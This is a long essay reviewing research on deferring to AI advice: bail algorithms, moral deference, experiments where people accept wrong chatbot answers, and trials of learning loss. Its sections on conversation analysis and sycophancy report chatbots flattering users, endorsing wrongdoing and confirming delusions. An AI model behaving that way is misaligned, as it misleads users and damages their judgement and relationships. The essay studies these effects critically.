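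Professionals vary in how well they judge when to override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who set bail with an algorithm's help. When they overrode it, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff at a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from a wider set of studies that people are typically wrong about when to depart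 from an algorithm.

Most of this evidence comes from systems much weaker than today's. Where systems have become more accurate, the ratio people need has risen too, and nothing suggests that their ability to pick out errors has kept pace.

People may contribute more if they answer before seeing the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI judge a case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. This procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. By the same rough arithmetic, that makes it only as good as the AI alone. The procedure also requires people who can still solve the problem unaided.

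### What does the calculation leave out?

The calculation assumes that p is known, but users of a chatbot rarely know how often it is right about questions like theirs, and a high average can hide a subject on which it does badly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives a sensible condition for treating a tool as an authority, which is that people understand well enough what it can and can't do. People understand this about calculators, but it is harder to say where a chatbot's competence ends when one paragraph can cover both eyesight rules and how a proud man will take bad news. An adviser's accuracy also doesn't show whether its errors reach everyone at once, as they may when many people consult the same model.

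The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does harm L and rejecting a correct one does harm c, overriding the adviser does less harm on average than deferring when d/f is greater than p/(1 − p) multiplied by c/L. For an adviser that is right 99% of the time, the break-even value of d/f falls from 99 to about 0.5 if accepting a wrong answer is 200 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A patient should therefore question a surprising drug dose even if her doubts are usually unfounded, because calling a pharmacist takes little effort and an overdose could kill her.

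Deferring to a better judge also doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Someone who follows an oracle can be right as often as the oracle is without getting any better at explaining why or at handling a new case. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where the others went wrong, not to swap those reasons for the teacher's conclusion. He calls someone who helps in this way a Socratic authority, and such a person may not know the answer.

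Responsibility is harder to measure than accuracy. A hospital can discipline a doctor, and a patient can sue her, but neither can do this to an algorithm. If she approves its diagnoses because she knows that her objections usually make things worse, she is still answerable for judgements she didn't make. It might be more honest to hold the hospital responsible for choosing the system.

### Could the AI be part of the user's mind?

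When we talk of deferring to a tool, we assume that the tool is separate from the person using it. Clark and Chalmers challenged this assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998) by imagining Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as another person would recall it. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for others, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. The philosopher Gertler separates this claim about belief from a less contentious part of the argument, that a calculator someone always carries and uses can be part of her thinking process.

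If this is right, it would be unfair to say that Otto has poor judgement because he does badly without his notebook, and it might be equally unfair to test chatbot users without their chatbots. Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that building hybrid thinking systems is basic to human nature. He also thinks people will need to get better at deciding what to trust.

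A chatbot is only partly like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers required the resource to be constantly available, easy to reach and automatically trusted. For heavy users, a chatbot may meet all three conditions. Automatic trust looks like automation bias in a user of AI, but here it counts towards making the tool part of the mind. However, Otto wrote down the address because he had already accepted it, whereas a chatbot supplies conclusions that its user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that past acceptance was essential. If it isn't, a company could put new beliefs into its customers' minds by updating a model.

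The Cosmos Institute's essay *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes tools that extend human abilities from tools that simulate judgement by producing ready-made options. People who use the second kind still choose, but mostly from the options it offers. A chatbot can be either kind. It works much like Otto's notebook when the woman uses it to keep track of her father's appointments, but if it tells her what she owes him, the comparison with the notebook gives little support for calling the answer hers.

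### Are questions of right and wrong different?

Hardwig limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and for moral reasoning he pointed to a different model, a dialogue between presumed equals. Many people also feel that morality is a special case. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines that Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong and simply believes her. Nobody would object if Eleanor took her friend's word about which train to catch. Hills thinks Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but that she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong that would let her explain it and judge similar cases. Hills thinks people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons.

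Sarah McGrath's different explanation is that people can't check a moral expert's record. Anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, but they would have to use their own moral judgements to score a moral adviser. If so, the problem is identifying the better judge, and there is no reliable value of p for the override calculation.

David Enoch argued in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if I have good reason to think someone else is more reliable about a moral question, and I follow my own view anyway, I expose other people to a greater risk that I will wrong them. My wish to understand doesn't seem a good enough excuse. Zagzebski agrees that moral beliefs can rest on authority in the same way as other beliefs, though she accepts that testimony can't pass on moral understanding. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Eleanor can stop eating meat on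 her friend's word today and later work out why she should, which Hills gives her a reason to do.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu tried to avoid the problem of authority. Their proposed system would start from the user's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts, and work out what those principles imply, without human haste or bias. It would be an expert on applying the user's values, not on what they should be. This suits someone who wants to avoid products made with forced labour but has no time to research suppliers. It suits the woman less well, because although she can tell the system that she values both safety and independence, she doesn't know how to rank them here and may find out only by thinking about the case.

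In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers made the related criticism that a user who enters her values and receives a verdict remains too passive. Their assistant would instead question her, supply facts, ask what she means by her terms and point out faulty logic, leaving the conclusion to her. This resembles the questioning that Koralus recommends for reaching erotetic equilibrium. But the approach loses part of an adviser's appeal, because a person who reasons badly can answer every question and still reach a cruel conclusion.

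Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was much closer to an oracle. They trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and it returned short verdicts such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Human raters approved of about 92% of its answers to the test questions. Members of the public soon got worse answers from it, including approval of genocide if it made everybody happy. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the project confused what people say about right and wrong with what is right and wrong, and gave averaged opinions unwarranted authority.

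With a p of 92%, the break-even ratio would be 11.5, and most people should defer to Delphi. But that percentage measures agreement with raters. If the raters share a prejudice, a system can score highly by repeating it, and anyone who overrides the system will count as mistaken. Newer models avoid Delphi's crude errors. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), participants rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. Such ratings measure how persuasive and thoughtful the advice seems, but they don't solve McGrath's problem.

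### What is judgement worth if the adviser is nearly always right?

People value their own judgement partly because it helps them get things right, and it helps less as advisers improve. Even someone who corrected every error and spoiled no correct answer could raise accuracy only by the adviser's error rate, which is 30 percentage points for an adviser who is right 70% of the time and one point for an adviser who is right 99% of the time. That one point may still matter a great deal if the remaining errors are disastrous, and people need some judgement to choose advisers at all.

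Judgement may also be worth having in itself. Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that someone might be guided along a good path without using his own faculties, but asked what his comparative worth as a human being would then be. If Mill was right that such a life lacks something, even a guide that is always right wouldn't supply it.

Judging for oneself matters more for some questions than for others. Few people lose much by never working out their own tax, while a person who had never formed a view of her own about what she owes her parents would be missing something important. As advisers improve, people who insist on their own judgement also give up more accuracy. A person may reasonably accept a greater risk of error when she alone would bear the consequences. In the father's case, cyclists and pedestrians would share the risk, so the woman has good reason to accept a reliable estimate of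 how dangerous his driving is, even if she wants to decide for herself how much his independence should count.

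## Do people stop checking when an AI system gives them an answer?

Deferring to a good adviser works best if people still notice the occasional answer that needs checking. Some researchers have tested whether people do by giving them an AI system that is often wrong and recording what they do with its answers. Others have asked workers how hard they think when they use AI, or searched real conversations for signs that users were handing over their judgement. All of this evidence concerns people who still have the system, so it can't show what happens to their abilities once it is gone.

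### What if the advice is nearly always wrong?

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some people had an AI tool.

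The researchers chose details too minor to appear much in online text, because language models tend to make up answers about such things. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. After the first experiment they stopped running it live and showed people one of three answers that it had already given to each question. Asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, it had answered a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. (It is a sea monster or a griffin.)

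| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: same, plus confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3: stored answers on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
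| 4: stored answers appear automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that with AI advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different experiments. The "I don't know" figures are from the 310 people in experiment 1b, the accuracy figures pool the groups in experiments 2 to 4 that had no money at stake, and the confidence figures are from experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence. People without AI said "I don't know" much less often in experiment 2, perhaps because having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

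The 9% mostly reflects how bad the advice was. By the researchers' scoring key, one or two of the eighteen stored answers count as right, so someone who copied the tool every time would score between 6% and 11%. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People using one of those would probably have done better than people with no AI. Still, people with the tool answered more questions and got fewer right than people without it, so some of them must have given up a correct answer that they knew or would have guessed.

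The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad. If you have no idea what pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and a tool's answer is "falcon", you have some reason to write "falcon", especially when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. Advice from a friend who claimed to have seen the film might have had the same effect, but no group got advice from a friend.

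The versions with money at stake are better evidence of poor judgement. Participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they could avoid any loss by giving that answer every time. They consulted the tool a little less and got more answers right than people with nothing at stake. But based on the averages in experiment 3, people with AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

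In experiment 4 the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines, and "I don't know" answers again almost disappeared. The main weakness of all five experiments is that they used one narrow kind of question and a tool that was almost always wrong. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so they measured how often people accepted the advice but not whether they checked it.

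### What if it is right half the time?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI gave the right answer. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

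In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone in a laboratory and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

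Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, as using a tool while still reasoning for oneself. But they infer surrender from the answer a person gives, so they count someone who works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing the same as someone who pastes the answer in.

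The 80% also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so some who accepted a wrong answer would have reached it unaided. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51%, five points more than people working alone. They rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. When an adviser is right half the time, checking helps if this ratio is above 1, so their checking was useful and they would have gained from doing more. (The true ratio is slightly lower, because people who rejected a wrong answer didn't always find the right one.) Their confidence was 12 points higher than that of people working alone, more than the gain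 in accuracy justified.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when it was right but only 12% when it was wrong. So people in a hurry, who have the most to gain from a correct answer, are also badly placed to notice a wrong one.

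In the third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because payment and feedback came together, we can't tell which of them helped. Feedback is also much scarcer in ordinary life. The woman deciding about her father's driving, for example, won't be told whether she made the right decision.

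People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. In the second and third experiments, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it, so its presence on the screen seems to have little effect. The main limitation is that these results come from single sessions with one kind of puzzle and a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give wrong answers. A current system would rarely fail on such puzzles, so users would have less reason to check its answers and less practice at checking.

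### What do people at work report?

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, from social workers to programmers. They asked each person for three real examples of using AI at work, and how much critical thinking each had involved. This produced more than 900 examples. Workers who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported less critical thinking. Workers also described moving from doing tasks to overseeing them. The researchers were most worried about routine, low-stakes work, where people may simply rely on the AI.

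This survey relies on self-reported effort, and people are bad at reporting checks they forgot to make. It had no comparison group working without AI, and it didn't measure the quality of the finished work. The link with trust could also run in either direction. A programmer may check less because she trusts the tool, or she may trust it because she checked its first fifty answers and found them correct.

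Al-Sibai (2025) reported the survey under the headline *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The survey can't support that claim, because participants reported their effort on particular tasks and took no test of their skills.

### What happens in real conversations?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of judgement in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

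A transcript rarely reveals whether a user has been disempowered, since it doesn't show what she really values or what she does next. The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to the potential a doctor has to disempower a patient, even if the doctor always acts well, because the doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it.

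One Claude model filtered out conversations in which the problem hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". If the woman occasionally asked what the chatbot thought she owed her father, that would probably be mild. Regularly asking it whether she was a good daughter would be moderate. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

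| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

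Rates were much higher for personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Users mostly invited it, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" They seldom pushed back, and often took a complete script for a message to a partner or relative and said they would send it.

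These rates measure the potential for distortion, not actual harm. A conversation can have high potential for distorted value judgements because the user hands the judgement over, even if she would stand by the answer after considering every question she ought to. By Koralus's test, that judgement could still be her own. The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

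The severe rates are also less certain than they look. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that includes cases where the model rated a conversation severe and a person would have rated it moderate. For actions, moderate cases are about fifty times as common as severe ones, so if the model wrongly rated 2% of the moderate cases as severe, that could account for the entire severe rate.

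The study's main weakness for this question is that it has no comparison group. People also get judgements about their partners from friends, horoscopes and internet forums, and nobody has rated a million of those conversations on the same scale.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify those cases. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, but their ratings suggest that a company can't rely on complaints to find this problem.

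### Why do people like a system that agrees with them?

In the conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common cause was sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training can reward sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. If the forum was right, a user learns little from such a model's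 approval. Even if the model endorsed everyone who was in the right, its approval would only about double the odds that the user was in the right.

In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for some people and not for others. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain this. People also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

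Agreement is appealing because it lets people go on thinking well of themselves without having to change anything. It can also feel like a check. If the woman complains that her father is being ridiculous about his keys and the chatbot agrees, she may think she has a second opinion when the chatbot has only repeated hers. People took their answers from the AI with the film questions and the puzzles, but here the user supplies the answer herself.

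Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do, and didn't follow them to see whether they apologised. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show how talking to either version compares with thinking alone. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people more stubborn, or the other one may have made them more generous.

### One AI system or none

The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave compare people who have AI help with people who have none. Cheng and colleagues compare two versions of one chatbot, and the other two studies have no control group. The experiments are fairly good evidence that people accept many wrong answers while using AI. But none of these studies gave anyone a second system to consult, so they can't show whether a single source is worse than several.

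Marcoccia and colleagues could have tested this with their three stored answers, which disagreed on all six questions. Anyone who saw all three answers to one question, "boar", "crocodile" and "wolf", would have had good reason to say "I don't know", even though the same model gave all three.

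## Do people lose ability once the AI system is taken away?

A student who solves more problems with a chatbot may have learned more, or the chatbot may have solved them for her, and her score would be the same either way. Yan and Gašević (2026) conclude in *Agentivism* that good work is no longer enough evidence of learning when learners can delegate so much of it. They would judge learning by what a learner can later explain, adapt and apply with less support.

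People's scores usually fall when a chatbot is taken away, because it was doing part of the work, so a fall alone doesn't show that they have lost ability. Researchers need a comparison group that never had AI, and they have to test everyone without it. Ideally they assign people to groups at random, so that the keenest students don't all end up in one. If the people who had AI then do worse, using it left them less able than they would otherwise have been. They may also do equally well, or better, since a chatbot can give explanations as well as answers.

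### Nearly a thousand mathematics students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already met, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Only the practice period differed. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to practise with their books and notes, and others with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

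One chatbot was unrestricted and worked much like ChatGPT. The other was a guided tutor, instructed to give hints but not the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Each score below is the average for students without AI plus the estimated effect.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
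| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than students without AI, a gap of about five points out of 100 (95% interval roughly one to ten). The guided group's score halved between practice and exam, but these students did about as well as those who had never had AI, so the fall did not mean they had lost ability.

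The unrestricted chatbot was also bad at mathematics. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where it made more errors of logic, students' practice scores were much lower, but their scores on the matching exam problems barely changed. The researchers conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking, rather than because it had taught them wrong methods.

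This is probably right, but it is less certain for a chatbot that makes no mistakes. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss with an error-free chatbot is 3.5 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. Unlike the other chatbot, the guided tutor withheld answers and had the correct ones, and either difference could have prevented the harm.

Students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those who had used the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether AI has affected their abilities.

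### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a smaller trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers. All of them regularly used Python, but none had used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

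The AI group scored about 50%, roughly 15 percentage points lower than the others. (The paper reports the gap as 17%, but also as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. People also need debugging skills to check AI-written code, so those who relied on the assistant may have become less able to notice when it fails.

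The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
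| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, so spending longer wasn't enough to score well.

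Anthropic says in its summary of the trial that the analysis doesn't establish that the habits in the table caused the scores, so the table shouldn't be read as a list of instructions. Some groups contain only two or three people, and everyone chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who is curious about Trio will probably ask more questions and would also have learned more without AI.

### Do people give up sooner?

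People might also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three online experiments with adults in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In two of them, people did fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get it. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test.

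People could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty either, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as giving up.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

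The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it, which left more of the weaker participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a short pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

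A six-point gap after about ten minutes of help is still notable. This time the AI had the right answers, so AI mistakes can't explain the gap, which removes some of the doubt left by the mathematics trial.

The loss was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems in the second experiment, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints. But people who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group that never had it. Both groups had worked through the same problems unaided, so the AI can hardly explain that difference. The people who chose not to use it were probably more motivated or more able, even though the pretest found no significant difference between the groups. If self-selection can produce a 12-point gap, it can also account for much of the gap between people who asked for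 answers and those who asked for hints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. The results may have more ordinary explanations, since the comparison group had just had more practice and some people may have been annoyed to lose a tool they were relying on. To allow for that annoyance, the researchers also took a sidebar away from the comparison group in the second and third experiments, but it had contained only worked examples or test tips, which few people would miss as much.

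Online experiments also depend on participants following the rules. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and they later used screen recordings to check. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, and it is hard to predict which group would benefit more from ignoring that request.

### An essay study and a survey

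Two earlier studies are often cited in this debate. The first is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

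People who didn't write a sentence can't be expected to remember it, and forgetting it doesn't mean that they write worse. The more relevant evidence is from a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it. Only 18 people came back, nine for each switch. The nine who had lost ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised writing alone, but nobody in that session continued under their original condition, and connectivity doesn't measure how well someone writes. A difference among so few people could also easily disappear in a larger study.

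Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain for *AI Tools in Society* (2025) and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking and to report more cognitive offloading. Younger people used AI more and scored lower. The survey measured each person only once, so it can't show whether AI use weakened their thinking or whether people who dislike hard thinking are drawn to AI. Liu and colleagues say they ran their experiments partly because such work lacks causal evidence.

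### When people end up better off

Some trials have found the opposite of the mathematics result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They barred half the students from using AI and let the rest use any AI tool, which about two thirds of that group did.

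On a test without AI straight afterwards, students in the AI group scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays were little better than the others' while they had AI, but in the second session, when everybody wrote unaided, they wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. Each essay required students to analyse a problem, such as which obstacle to carbon capture matters most, and support their view with evidence. This is closer to judgement than fractions or a quiz about code, but still quite different from deciding what one owes a parent.

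The result has several weaknesses. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. Students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. The result also depends heavily on the time limit. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish early, and the researchers say their result doesn't imply that widespread use would raise learning overall.

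Nearly half of the students who used AI mainly had it explain things, and about a third mainly had it do the work. The second group wrote much better essays with AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later. They missed a chance to improve by handing over the work, but on average they did no worse than students who never had AI.

Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the mathematics trial, the unrestricted chatbot had an estimated effect of −0.19 standard deviations. Gains often came from systems that coached students, and losses from settings where AI could do the practice for them. Because the average combines such different systems, it is a poor guide to what happens to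 people who use AI as an oracle.

A separate meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This doesn't support the idea that the harm builds up over time, though using AI for longer isn't the same as waiting longer before the test.

The most encouraging evidence from work is that customer-service agents kept part of the benefit of an AI assistant when it was unavailable. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 agents whose assistant suggested replies during live chats with customers. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15%. During software outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was larger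 for those who had used it longer.

The mathematics students experienced the reverse, and the way the assistant worked may explain the difference. Its suggestions drew on the conversations of the company's best agents, so new agents saw examples of good practice all day. Agents also had to decide whether to use each suggestion, and soon learned from the customer whether it had worked. However, the outages were short, and the finding concerns how quickly agents dealt with familiar kinds of problem, so it doesn't show whether they got better at handling new ones.

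### Failing to learn and losing a skill

A trainee who never learns to debug and a veteran who forgets how may end up equally unable to do it, but only the veteran has lost an ability. Writers on medical education have started to call the trainee's problem "never-skilling". The trials with mathematics students, programmers and Middlebury undergraduates measured how much people learn with AI, because all the participants were learning or reviewing new material, so these trials can't show that AI takes away skills people already have.

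To show that, researchers would have to measure a skill before people start using AI, let them use it for a long time, and then test them without it. The second fraction experiment comes closest among the trials, because most adults learned fractions at school and everyone took a pretest. Scores fell 11 points from the pretest to the final problems among people who used the AI for answers, while the comparison group's scores stayed level. But a few minutes of copying can't have erased years of schooling. It's likelier that their effort or concentration dipped, and this might have passed by the next morning. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

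The customer-service agents got faster, even though they had used their assistant for longer and many had done the job before it arrived. This is evidence against a general rule that people lose any skill they share with a machine. Doctors and pilots who trained before automation reached their work are better groups to study for a real loss of skill.

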